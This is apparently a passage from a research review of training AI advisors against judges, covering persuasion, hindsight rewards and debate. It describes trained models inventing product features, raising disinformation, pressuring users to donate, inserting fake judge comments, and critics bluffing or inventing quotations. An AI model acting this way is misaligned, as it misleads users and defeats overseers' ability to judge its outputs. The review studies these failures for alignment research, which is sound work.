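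However, human approval did depend partly on whether the advisor was right. In the other experiment, 192 people each discussed four questions with GPT-3.5, which had three of the four right. They ended up 71% correct, again below what they would have scored by copying the model's answers (here 75%). But their belief in the model's answer, measured in log-odds, rose by 1.51 when the model was right and by 0.80 when it was wrong. Someone who started at even odds would end at about 82% for a right answer and 69% for a wrong one. If the advisor were rewarded with these probabilities, it would gain 0.19 by arguing for any answer and another 0.13 if that answer was right. This signal is usable but weak, and it comes from an advisor that nobody had yet trained to persuade people.

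An earlier study by Bowman and others (2022) had more hopeful results, with people using a chatbot doing better than either the people or the chatbot alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed its data and found that, on factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer correctly. This is consistent with people answering for themselves when they know the answer and copying the model otherwise. That habit stops helping once the model knows everything the person knows.

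### Training on an audience's votes

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) trains an advisor on judges' verdicts. The advisor, an 8-billion-parameter model, reads an Amazon product description and writes two sales pitches. Twenty simulated customers, all played by GPT-4o mini with different personalities, read both pitches but not the description, and each chooses one. The simpler of the two training methods, rejection fine-tuning, discards the losing pitch and trains the model to imitate the winning one, including the reasoning that preceded it. The other method, text feedback, also trains the model to predict what each customer thought of the pitches. El and Zou did the same with campaign statements that the model wrote from candidates' biographies and social media posts it wrote from news articles. Neither pitch responds to the other, so nobody in the exchange points out a false claim.

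The paper's abstract reports a 6.3% increase in sales with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, a 4.9% gain in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation, and a 7.5% boost in engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. The gains are percentage points above an even split against the untrained model, so "6.3%" means winning about 56% of contests. The increases in deception and disinformation are relative to a low starting rate. The sales and election pairs each combine figures from different training runs. The model with the 6.3-point sales gain had 5.7% more misrepresentation, and the one with 22.3% more election disinformation gained 2.4 points in vote share.

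The table groups the figures by run for the models trained with text feedback. Another model, GPT-4o, compared each message with its source to detect false claims.

| Task and model | Wins against untrained model | Messages with false claims, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9% | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Sales, Qwen3-8B | 50.5% | 0.91% → 1.27% |
| Elections, Llama-3.1-8B | 54.9% | 5.08% → 6.41% |
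| Elections, Qwen3-8B | 53.0% | 5.70% → 7.23% |
| Social media, Llama-3.1-8B | 52.4% | 7.78% → 5.53% |
| Social media, Qwen3-8B | 57.5% | 1.66% → 4.79% |

In the sales task, Llama made about three more misleading pitches per thousand after training. Qwen's increase in false posts on social media was much larger, from 17 per thousand to 48. In one example from this task, a model trained with text feedback changed an article's "at least 78" dead to 80. Llama's rate of false posts fell on the same task while its engagement rose, so higher engagement doesn't always require more falsehood.

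Even so, bad behaviour became more frequent in 18 of 20 comparisons across both training methods, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. These comparisons also cover populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe acts. It is less clear that the falsehoods helped the models win votes. Under rejection fine-tuning, Qwen's misrepresentation in sales rose by 57% while its win rate rose by less than a tenth of a point. Some of the increase in bad behaviour may come from fine-tuning itself. A control model trained on randomly chosen pitches would help to separate that effect from the effect of training for approval.

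The simulated customers were a reasonable stand-in for real ones, at least in how often they preferred the trained model's descriptions. El and Zou showed people pairs of product descriptions written by Llama before and after training. People preferred the trained model's description in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), and the simulated customers had preferred it 55.9% of the time. Neither group could see what the product was made of, so a trained model that invented the detail that a watch case was "silicone" got as much credit as it would have for a true detail.

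### A user who resists

One possible remedy is a judge that is harder to please. In *Stop Training Against Soft Users*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that dialogue systems learn brittle habits from simulated users who agree too readily, so they train the simulated user to resist. In their main task, the dialogue system acts as the advisor and has eight exchanges to persuade the user to donate to Save the Children.

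The reward depends on the user's state of mind, which the program describes with three short texts (what the user believes, wants and intends) and three numbers for receptivity, confidence and mood. A frozen model estimates this state after every exchange. The program then measures how far the user has moved from their own starting point towards a target state, in which they trust the charity and intend to donate now. If $\Delta s$ is the movement in one exchange, the two rewards in the persuasion task are

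$$r_{\text{system}} = \Delta s - 0.25\,\lVert \hat z - z \rVert^2, \qquad r_{\text{user}} = -\Delta s + 0.5\,q$$

Here $z$ is the frozen model's estimate of the user's state and $\hat z$ is the system's own estimate from the dialogue, so the system loses reward for misreading the user. $q$ is 1 if a separate judge finds the user's reply rational and −1 if irrational. A user who moves 0.2 towards donating for a good reason earns 0.3, and one who does not move, for no reason, earns −0.5. Training first updates the system with the user frozen, then updates the user with the system frozen.

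Liu and colleagues also give the system hand-written planning aids when it talks to users, such as a warm-up stage and prompts to ask for a commitment. This table shows how a 4-billion-parameter system performed against the resisting user in 99 test dialogues, with and without each component. A success counts as rational only if the user's replies up to that point averaged a $q$ of at least 0.7.

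| System | Success | Rational success |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 57.6% | 45.5% |
| Planning aids, no self-play | 61.6% | 38.4% |
| Self-play, no planning aids | 62.6% | 39.4% |
| Self-play and planning aids | 78.8% | 56.6% |

Self-play alone barely raised the success rate, and its rational success rate was no better than that of supervised training. Combining the two did best on both measures, but the lead over supervised training in rational success could be chance, with a 95% interval from −2 to 24 points. When only the warm-up stage was removed, the system still succeeded in 72.7% of dialogues, but only 28.3% were rational successes, because it had learned to ask for money early.

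The trained user also didn't always resist. In the emotional-support task, the full system succeeded with 99% of the ordinary users and 100% of the trained ones. In second-hand bargaining, the trained seller gave the buyer good deals more often than a seller that only imitated people, so Liu and colleagues call the trained seller "soft" in that task. They set the weight on $q$ to zero in every task except persuasion. Adversarial training doesn't guarantee a tough opponent, so the opponent's toughness needs to be measured separately.

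Liu and colleagues had people check the automated labels. The human checkers agreed with the rationality judge on 91.8% of 425 turns. In all 100 dialogues they checked, they also agreed with a separate outcome judge about whether the user had agreed to donate by the end. These audits show that people label the transcripts much as the judges do, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the audits don't show how the system would perform with real users.

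A more basic limitation is that the reward did not measure whether the user ought to donate. In ten of the 21 dialogues where the system failed to get a donation, it pressured the user repeatedly, sometimes after they had said they couldn't afford it. The rationality judge looks for "a concrete and honest reason" to change one's mind, but it has no independent facts about the charity to check the system's claims against. Resistance means the advisor has to be more persuasive to earn the reward, but the reward is still for persuasion.

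### Asking the judge after the consequences

Another remedy is to delay the judge's score rather than make the judge less gullible. In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) have the judge rate advice after seeing a simulation of what happened next.

Their main setting is a shop where a chatbot sees the price and eight features of each of three products, such as televisions. The shopper, played by a larger language model, can't see the features and has a requirement, such as 8K resolution. After the conversation, the shopper buys one product or none. The shopper's true utility is 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that fails the requirement. For a product that meets it, the utility is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. For example, paying $800 when the cheapest suitable television costs $600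 gives a utility of 0.75.

When Liang and colleagues trained the chatbot on ratings that shoppers gave right after the conversation, satisfaction rose steadily but true utility fell below zero, meaning the average shopper would have done better to buy nothing. In one example, the chatbot claimed that two of the three televisions had 8K resolution, when none did. A chatbot trained on ratings that shoppers gave after seeing the simulated outcome said that no option met the requirement. Under this training, satisfaction and utility rose together.

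The reason is visible in what each rating estimates. In simplified notation,

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\big[U(s,z)\big], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}\big[U(s,z)\big]$$

where $s$ is the state of the world (including the television's real resolution), $z$ is the shopper's state of mind after the conversation, $b$ is what the shopper believes about the world and $P$ is what the simulator believes. The expected utility $U$ depends on $z$ in both cases, because the shopper's state of mind determines what they buy. Under foresight, $z$ also determines what the shopper thinks the purchase is worth, and a false claim about resolution raises that value directly. Under hindsight the chatbot can raise the value only by changing the purchase. This works only if the simulator's beliefs don't depend on the conversation, which in practice means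 keeping the conversation out of its prompt.

Liang and colleagues argue that the simulator needn't be accurate, since its errors don't depend on the chatbot's words and the chatbot therefore gains nothing by distorting what it says. This is true of the chatbot's words, but its advice still determines which purchase the simulator evaluates. If the simulator overrates one brand, the chatbot gets a higher reward by steering every shopper to that brand, without having to mislead the simulator. Hindsight removes the reward for creating false expectations, but the chatbot can still be rewarded for finding and exploiting the simulator's errors.

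Immediate ratings also raised satisfaction and lowered utility in restaurant recommendations and course advice, and hindsight again improved utility. When Liang and colleagues trained chatbots only on shopping, those trained with hindsight became more truthful on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, while those trained on immediate ratings did worse than the untrained model on tests of this kind. People in an online study also reported more satisfaction with the hindsight-trained chatbot and made choices that served them better. All these tasks are unusually easy to simulate, though, because a short table of features determines whether a choice was good.

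### Rewarding the advisor for somebody else's success

*How to Train Your Advisor* trains an advisor on results alone, without rating its advice. In a tax task, GPT-4.1 mini receives a taxpayer's details and the full filing instructions, then makes a first attempt at calculating the amount due. The advisor, a small open model, reads the attempt and writes advice, and GPT-4.1 mini revises its answer. The advisor's reward is 1 if the final figure is correct and 0 if it isn't. GPT-4.1 mini scored 64.8% alone. Advice from the untrained advisor lowered its score to 52.0%, and advice from the trained one raised it to 76.8%.

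With only 25 test cases, a gain of 12 points is three tax returns, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But the same advisor, with no further training, also raised the stronger GPT-5.2 from 67.2% to 85.6%, which suggests that it had learned to give useful advice and not just to exploit quirks of GPT-4.1 mini. Transfer was weaker in translation from Kalamang, a language with very few speakers. The advisor raised GPT-4o mini's score from 33.1 to 45.8 but GPT-5's only from 46.2 to 47.8, probably because GPT-5 already had most of the knowledge that GPT-4o mini was missing.

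This kind of reward teaches the advisor to preserve the outcomes it measures. On the software tasks, an untrained advisor that aimed at efficiency saved Gemini 2.5 Flash some steps but cut its success rate by almost nine percentage points. Training the advisor on a reward for both correctness and speed recovered those points and added less than one step, so the trained advisor still saved steps without lowering the success rate. A reward for speed alone would have given the advisor no reason to restore the success rate.

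An advisor can also learn unstated preferences from results. In one task, the system writes reviews for named users, each with a preference that the prompt doesn't mention. Across three such tasks, advisors that saw only the scores helped GPT-5 reach 85% to 100% of the available reward, compared with 40% to 60% for methods that search for one fixed prompt. The experimenters knew the preferences and based the scores on them, so the advisors were learning from known correct answers that they couldn't see.

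*Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* (Koyluoglu, 2026) also starts from results but turns them into examples for the advisor to imitate. Reinforcement learning is slow when each attempt takes an agent several minutes, as in financial research. The method first runs the agent on training questions, collects its failures and sorts them into a short list of strategies and a longer list of specific fixes. It then runs the agent again under every strategy and records which one scored best on each question. A teacher model is given the correct answers and all the attempts, and writes the advice that would have helped. A small advisor learns to write the same advice from the question alone.

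On FrontierFinance, a set of 220 expert-written research questions, the advisor raised a commercial agent's score from 52.9% to 56.6%. The agent's own high-effort setting scored 56.0% but cost more, so the advisor's clearer advantage is the 37% saving per question. (Koyluoglu works for Samaya AI, which makes the agent.) On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the share of tasks a small open model fully completed rose from 3.8% to 23.2%.

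When several strategies tie, the method records "do nothing" as the correct advice, because otherwise the advisor learns to interfere where it can't help. The advisor can learn from the teacher's hindsight advice only if it could have worked out that advice from the question. For example, it can learn "click the size the customer asked for", since the size is in the request, but not advice that depends on a fact known only from the answer key.

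### When the score attaches to the wording

Scoring the text of the advice is faster than scoring the advised party's work, but it can be risky when the measure is chosen because it is easy to compute. Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Guardian-as-an-Advisor*. Their advisor reads a user's query before the main model does, labels it harmful or harmless and writes a short explanation. If there is something to warn about, the explanation goes in front of the query and the main model decides how to respond, whereas most such filters block the query. The training data pairs each query with a reference label and an explanation written by another model, DeepSeek-R1.

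When the reward counted keywords shared with the reference, the advisor could label a query harmful, argue in the explanation that it was harmless, and still score well. Huang and colleagues replaced the keyword count with a language-model judge that gives a reward of 1 only if there is exactly one label, the label is correct, and the explanation agrees with both the label and the reference. They also found that when the harmless queries used for reinforcement learning resembled those from the earlier supervised stage, the advisor reached a nearly perfect reward while getting worse at recognising new harmless queries. Improving the judge would not fix this, so they now require some of the harmless data to come from sources the advisor has not seen.

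The finished advisor gave the right label with a consistent explanation for 95.1% of harmless queries and 86.0% of harmful ones. Llama Guard 3, a conventional filter, recognised 96.1% of the harmful queries but only 57.1% of the harmless ones. Huang and colleagues report that the advice improves the main model's responses, but the reward measured agreement with a reference, not this improvement. Where the judge follows DeepSeek-R1's explanations, the advice can be only as good as those explanations.

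### Which kinds of alignment show up in a result

Suppose the table in the shopping task doesn't state a television's resolution, and the chatbot thinks there is a probability $q$ that it is 8K. If neither of the other two televisions is 8K, buying this one is worth $q - (1-q)$ on average and buying nothing is worth 0, so the reward favours a purchase whenever $q$ is above 50%. The chatbot therefore learns to be honest about features that decide the purchase, and to be somewhat cautious. How cautious depends on the −1 penalty for a wrong purchase, which the experimenters chose. Somebody choosing a medicine would want a much heavier penalty for a wrong recommendation.

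A results-based reward doesn't teach honesty when a lie leads to the same choice as the truth. Suppose product B is the cheapest that meets the requirement. A chatbot that describes all three products accurately and one that invents faults in A and C both sell product B, and both get a reward of 1, because the reward depends only on the decision. In the tax task, advice with a correct final figure gets the same reward whether its reasoning is good or bad. Scoring the advice itself could distinguish these cases if the judge could check the individual claims.

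It also matters whose result the reward measures. In El and Zou's experiments, a vote shows the audience's approval, but it is also the result a seller or candidate wants, so an advisor that maximises sales serves the seller. Liang and colleagues measured the shopper's utility instead, but that still leaves out people outside the exchange, such as those who later hear a false death toll repeated. An advisor learns to avoid harming them only if the reward includes their losses.

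Finally, people want to use advisor-judge training for many questions whose results they can't wait for. In Bowkis and colleagues' example of the honesty tests, waiting would risk the bad outcome that people want to avoid. A simulator could supply the outcome in advance, but it would need to predict how the model behaves, which is the question the judge couldn't answer.

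## Does a second, opposing advisor make the reward more reliable?

When no later result will show whether the advice was good, the judge has little to go on except the advice itself, and a lone advisor has no reason to point out the weak spots in its own case. Debate adds a second advisor that has a reason to point them out, because it earns its reward when the first one fails. But the second advisor can also earn reward for weak spots it has made up.

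### The 2018 proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced debate as a way to train models. Two copies of a model each answer a question, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge then picks the copy that gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, meaning one side's gain is the other's loss. After training, developers can use the model's answer without running the debate.

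In one example, two debaters argue about where the judge should go on holiday. The first says Alaska and the second says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge only has to follow this one line of argument until it reaches a point they can decide, without having to think of the passport problem themselves or compare every destination. Irving and colleagues compare this to an amateur watching two professionals play Go. The amateur can't evaluate the moves, but can see who won and conclude that the winner is probably the better player.

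The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, a debater facing a strong opponent does best by telling the truth as convincingly as it can, and self-play might find this strategy without being given the right answers. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as a hypothesis to test in each setting.

### What a debate can settle in principle

To see how far the method might reach, they replaced the human judge with a fast algorithm $H$ and gave the debaters unlimited computing power. ("Fast" here means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length.) With one advisor, the judge says yes to a question $q$ if

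$$\exists x \; H(q,x) = 1$$

In words, there is some statement $x$ that satisfies the judge. This covers the class of problems called NP, whose solutions may be hard to find but are quick to check, like a completed sudoku. With an opponent who replies once, the condition becomes

$$\exists x \,\forall y \; H(q,x,y) = 1$$

With an opponent, the advisor needs a statement that satisfies the judge whatever the opponent replies. If the number of turns can grow with the length of the question, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP, though nobody has proved it.

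One of the paper's examples is counting prime numbers. There are 78,498 primes below one million, and a judge who can only test one number at a time would need about a million tests to confirm that count. Suppose a debater claims 78,500. The rules require it to give separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range, and these must add up to its total. The true counts are 41,538 and 36,960, so at least one of the debater's figures is false. The opponent picks a half with a false count, and the debater has to split it again. After about 20 rounds they are arguing about a single number, so the judge only has to check the sums and test that number.

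The paper's only experiment used MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw just a few pixels of each image, and the debaters competed to convince it by choosing which pixels to reveal. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. Debaters could withhold pixels but not fake them. Irving and colleagues say debate needs this protection because the judge can't settle a dispute about something it is never shown, such as a coin.

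### Arguments that neither side can refute

In the prime-counting debate, the opponent has to know which half contains the false count. A debater with unlimited computing power can work it out, but a real one often can't. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, tested debate with human debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater can often build an obfuscated argument, one with a fatal error that is very hard to locate, and they had no fix for it.

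The standard example is a dispute about whether a large number is prime. Suppose the number has 600 digits and is the product of two 300-digit primes. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but doesn't find the factors. The dishonest debater says it is prime, divides the possible factors up to the number's square root into 1,000 ranges, and claims of each range that it contains no factor. Exactly one of these claims is false. The honest opponent can tell that one is false, but would have to factor the number to find out which, and no known method can do that for a number this large on today's computers. If the rules require the opponent to name the false claim, it has to guess, with one chance in 1,000 of being right, and the judge will almost always reward the lie.

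Keeping arguments short doesn't avoid the problem. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that reasoning which is short in a form an AI can check may be far too long to write out in a form a person can check. The debaters therefore have to break it into parts and examine only some of them, so the dishonest debater can hide the error in a part that isn't examined.

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), the first debater, the prover, still breaks its case into smaller claims, but the opponent, the estimator, gives each claim a probability and doesn't have to say which one is false. In the example, the estimator could give each range a 99.9% chance of containing no factor, which is consistent with one false claim in 1,000. The prover can't find the factor either, so it can't show that any of these probabilities is wrong.

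UK AISI, the AI Security Institute, says that this protocol works only if small changes in the probabilities don't change the conclusion. A proof whose 1,000 steps must all hold doesn't meet this condition. If each step independently has a 99.9% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is only 37%. An honest debater whose only argument is a long chain like this might therefore lose, even though every step is true.

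UK AISI's analysis sketches a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The safety case requires a solution to obfuscated arguments, reliable human judgement on the claims a debate ends with, and evidence that the models aren't deliberately avoiding winning strategies to keep training from reinforcing them. UK AISI doesn't yet know how to obtain that evidence. The debaters must also be trying to beat each other. Kenton and colleagues note that two already misaligned models could collude to fool the judge, and they expect debate training to work only on models that don't start out misaligned.

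Even debaters that try to win may lead to many mistakes, depending on what they minimise. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) considers a proposer and a responder that debate for many rounds. In the worst case for the responder, the proposer is always right and the responder loses every round whatever it says. A responder that minimises only its worst-case loss therefore has no reason to prefer a good strategy to a bad one. The paper constructs a case in which such debaters lead to many mistakes, but debaters that minimise regret lead to few. Regret is the difference between a debater's losses and those of the best strategy it could have used.

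### Training debaters on assigned sides

Experiments on debate measure judge accuracy, the share of verdicts that are correct, and policy accuracy, the share of the trained model's own answers that are correct. Developers who intend to keep the model and discard the debate want policy accuracy, so more accurate verdicts are useful to them only if they lead to better answers.

In 2024, Arnesen and colleagues measured judge accuracy in debates about short stories between copies of Llama-3-8B. After self-play, the model won 82.5% of its debates against the version from before self-play. The frozen judge was also 4 percentage points more accurate when two copies of the trained model debated each other. A 2023 attempt to train debaters had found no significant increase in judge accuracy.

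Arnesen and colleagues also trained a consultant to defend assigned answers. After training, the judge sided with the consultant 50% of the time, up from 36%, but the judge's accuracy didn't improve. They then tested how much of debate's advantage came from the judge simply hearing both sides. The table gives averages over all stages of training.

| What the judge read | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|
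| One consultant | 68% |
| A consultant for each answer, judged separately, with the scores averaged | 72% |
| A consultant for each answer, judged together | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Seven points of debate's nine-point advantage over a single consultant came from letting the judge compare a case for each answer. That leaves two points for anything the debaters gained from reading each other's speeches. The judge was also just as accurate after one-round debates, in which neither side could reply to the other. So debate helped, but there is little sign that refutation, the mechanism Irving and colleagues had in mind, was the reason. Either these small models were poor at refuting each other or their attempts did not help the judge.

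Training against an opponent affected what the advisor learned. The trained debater quoted 96% more words from the story than before self-play. The trained consultant quoted 70% fewer, although this figure is very uncertain. In the consultant's second speech, 98% of the quoted material had already appeared in its first. When Arnesen and colleagues replaced the judge with an untrained GPT-4o, the debaters that had won most often still won most often (the correlation between the two judges was 0.98). For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, so some of what they had learned probably worked only on the judge they trained with.

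This result has two limitations. Because the judge couldn't see the story, part of the benefit of debate may have come from showing the judge the right passage. The experimenters also assigned the answers instead of letting the model choose, so the experiment can't show whether debate training makes a model's answers more accurate.

### When a critic improves the verdict

In most newer experiments, one advisor, the proposer, writes its own answer, and the other, the critic, assesses it. The judge sees the question and the answer, so nobody has to fetch hidden evidence. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested whether a critic helps a weaker judge label answers correctly. They didn't train any of the models, and they used open consultancy as the baseline.

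The experiments used 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. They scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. If 75% of answers are right, a judge that accepts everything is 75% accurate but has a macro-F1 of only about 43%, because it never catches a wrong answer.

| Task | Debaters | Judge | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Change in macro-F1 from debate |
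|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |

The two small changes, +1.4 and −0.2, could easily be chance. The first gain fell from +14.0 to +7.3 with a simpler prompt. In the three pairings where debate helped, the judge accepted wrong answers less often, by 7 to 10 percentage points, and rejected right ones about as often as before. Accepting wrong answers is the better error to reduce in training, because it teaches the model to repeat them, while rejecting a right answer only withholds a reward.

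Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped in the pairings where the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. The debater's lead over the judge in solving the problems doesn't explain the results. On code, that lead was about the same in the first two rows, but debate helped in only one of them. In the two pairings without a benefit, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and judges did much less checking once they had a critique to read. They tended to report only that the critic disagreed. With only five pairings, the link between these two conditions and a benefit is a hypothesis, as Elasky and colleagues say, but a developer could test it with little effort before training anything.

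The effect of an opposing advisor may also depend on who judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports this difference between human and model judges. In its single-judge condition, two debaters argued for assigned statements over three rounds and were not allowed to concede. A training method that uses a small model as judge can't assume that the judge will benefit from debate as a person would.

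### Training a proposer against a critic

Kenton and colleagues of Google DeepMind did train the models and measured both kinds of accuracy. They started with a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model and used the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the frozen judge. The tasks were competition-style mathematics problems with known answers, but the reward did not use those answers. The judge could solve about 66% of the problems itself. The model in training began slightly below that and soon passed it, so for most of the training a weaker model was judging a stronger one.

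They compared three sources of reward. In the baseline, the judge read the proposer's solution and voted on it. In debate, a second copy of the model first wrote a critique. The third source was the answer key, as an approximate upper limit. The proposer's accuracy on problems outside the training set peaked at 72.6% in the baseline, 74.7% with debate and 77.3% with the answer key. Debate therefore closed

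$$\frac{74.7 - 72.6}{77.3 - 72.6} \approx 45\%$$

of the distance between the baseline and the answer key.

A gain of two points is small, and there were only three baseline runs, four debate runs and one run with the answer key. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.9% probability that debate has the higher peak, but they acknowledge that this figure is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

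The results after accuracy peaked matter more in practice. The baseline's accuracy fell while its reward kept rising, but with debate, accuracy stayed near its peak. The researchers could tell when the baseline was most accurate because they had an answer key, but a developer without one wouldn't know when to stop training.

To follow the judge's performance they used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

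$$\text{MCC} = \frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the numbers of right answers that the judge accepted and rejected, and $c$ and $d$ are the corresponding numbers for wrong answers. A perfect judge has an MCC of 1, and one that guesses has an MCC of 0. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are right, and the judge accepts 63 of those and 9 of the 30 wrong ones. Its MCC is 0.61. If it later accepts 69 right answers and 27 wrong ones, the average reward rises from 0.72 to 0.96, but its MCC falls to 0.20. The judge-truth gap grows from 2 points to 26 even though the answers have not improved. MCC fell steadily in the baseline but took much longer to fall with debate.

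In the transcripts, the baseline model learned to raise its reward by inserting fake comments from the judge or a critic, although the baseline had no critic. It did this in about 90% of solutions by the time training was 30% complete, and in nearly all of them by 60%. It also wrote in an authoritative tone and declared problems flawed. The judge's responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the proposer didn't develop these habits, though it still skipped steps and occasionally called a problem flawed.

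In an experiment with a fifth of the training data, the baseline's reward on training problems rose faster and its accuracy on new problems was worse. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a trick that fools the judge on one question tends to work on all of them, whereas mathematical skill is more specific to the question. If so, a model can learn the trick from only a few questions where the judge is easy to fool.

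Two simpler remedies made things worse. When the judge was shown two solutions and picked the better one, the model learned to exploit it even faster. Making the proposer write in short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy and didn't prevent the later decline.

The researchers also instructed the proposer to give wrong answers. Its accuracy started much lower, but training brought it back to about the usual peak in both debate and the baseline, presumably because solving the problem was still the easiest way to win. This is a mild test, since a model can unlearn an instruction more easily than a habit from earlier training.

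### What the critic learns

The critic in this experiment was not reliably honest. Its default prompt told it to put the truth first and to confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training, but its reward was higher whenever the judge rejected the solution, and by the end it rarely conceded anything. It pointed out real gaps in the reasoning but also complained about ambiguities in the wording of the problem. It behaved the same way when the prompt told it to argue against the solution from the start.

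Kenton and colleagues accept a critic that lies, as long as the proposer ends up writing correct solutions, because they keep only the proposer's first answer at deployment. They compare the ideal critic to a defence lawyer who argues the client's case whatever the facts. The actual critic fell short of this ideal. It used bold type and capital letters and told the judge that the solution contained a catastrophic flaw.

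When critiques had no length limit, the critic won almost every time because long texts swayed the judge, and the proposer's accuracy collapsed. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but also kept the critic from explaining subtle errors properly. Kenton and colleagues think debate training leads debaters to fool the judge unless something restrains them. Part of the problem comes from the order of turns, since the critic can adapt its attack to the solution, while the proposer has to prepare for any attack.

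Adding a third turn, in which the proposer answers the critique, made no difference with the ordinary judge. It helped when the researchers weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words. The critic often bluffed against this judge, inventing quotations or claiming that the proposer had misread the question. The proposer's rebuttals were full of capital letters and accusations, but with them the weakened judge trained a proposer almost as accurate as the one the ordinary judge trained with critiques alone.

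The difficulty may lie more in the judge than in the critic. In a separate experiment, the researchers used the answer key to train a critic on solutions from a fixed model. The critic learned to classify the solutions correctly when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the frozen judge to the correct verdict. Even when a critic can tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, the judge may be too inconsistent or too resistant to persuasion to reach the right verdict.

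But bad critiques don't always lead to bad answers. Kenton and colleagues describe preliminary work by Wells and others (2026), who also used reinforcement learning on mathematics debates. The proposer became more accurate even though the critic exploited the judge with spurious objections. This can happen because training compares solutions to the same question. Suppose a harsh critic lowers the judge's acceptance rate from 0.9 to 0.4 for right solutions and from 0.6 to 0.1 for wrong ones. If the judge rejects anything below 0.5, it now rejects every right solution, but right solutions still receive 0.3 more reward than wrong ones. The proposer can therefore keep learning even though the judge has become less accurate on right solutions. It stops learning only if the critic makes the judge equally likely to reject right and wrong solutions.

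Wells and others used problems that their model could already mostly solve, and Kenton and colleagues think this is why Wells and others restricted its reasoning. Both experiments show that a trained critic will try to fool the judge, but they therefore can't show how much damage this does on harder problems.

### Does the competition itself matter?

A critic could help simply because the judge has something more to read, in which case there would be no need to train it. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, looked at this in a preliminary study that imitates training without changing any weights. For each question, it sampled 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique, and a judge scored the combinations. It then applied best-of-n selection, which means drawing $n$ solutions and keeping the one with the highest score. If there are $N$ solutions in the pool,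 ranked from the lowest score to the highest, the one with rank $k$ survives with probability

$$\left(\frac{k}{N}\right)^{n} - \left(\frac{k-1}{N}\right)^{n}$$

With 50 solutions and ten draws, the top solution is selected about 18% of the time, compared with 2% for a single random draw. The group could select critiques the same way, by keeping the one that hurt the proposer most. Selecting only solutions imitates a proposer that improves against a fixed critic, while selecting both solutions and critiques imitates self-play.

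The debaters were copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the main test had 28 questions from programming, formal proofs and visual puzzles. Without a critic, stronger selection made the programming answers less accurate even as the judge's approval rose, but it made the puzzle answers about 20 points more accurate. Adding a critic reduced the damage where the judge was being fooled. Once there was a critic, selecting the strongest critiques made no significant difference to the proposer's accuracy. Rebuttals helped on programming and puzzles but hurt on formal proofs.

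Kenton and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion about the critic. In their preliminary runs, a proposer trained against a frozen critic did no better than the baseline, and they consider it essential to train the two together. The results may be compatible, because best-of-n can only choose among solutions the original model would write, whereas reinforcement learning can develop a new trick and use it on every question. A fixed critic may therefore be good enough against best-of-n but not against reinforcement learning. Arcadia Alignment mentions this limitation, and adds that its selection may have been too weak for a better critic to show a benefit.

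In *Does the Competitive Component of Adversarial Self-Play Improve Legal Reasoning?*, Kim (2026) compared training with and without an opponent more directly. A model drafts a legal argument, and a frozen copy of the model, updated periodically, attacks it. The model earns a "survival" reward if its argument withstands the attack, and a citation checker prevents either side from winning with invented authorities. The control model trained on the same material with similar compute, but without the opponent or the survival reward.

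The competition had no reliable benefit. In a blind comparison, an independent judge model chose the competitive model's argument 28 times and the control's 29 times, with 9 ties. A follow-up with a stronger opponent ended 32 to 32. In a test of withstanding attacks, the competitive model had a very slight disadvantage across 29 cases, 28 of which were ties. An early version of that test, with 18 cases, had suggested a 29% advantage.

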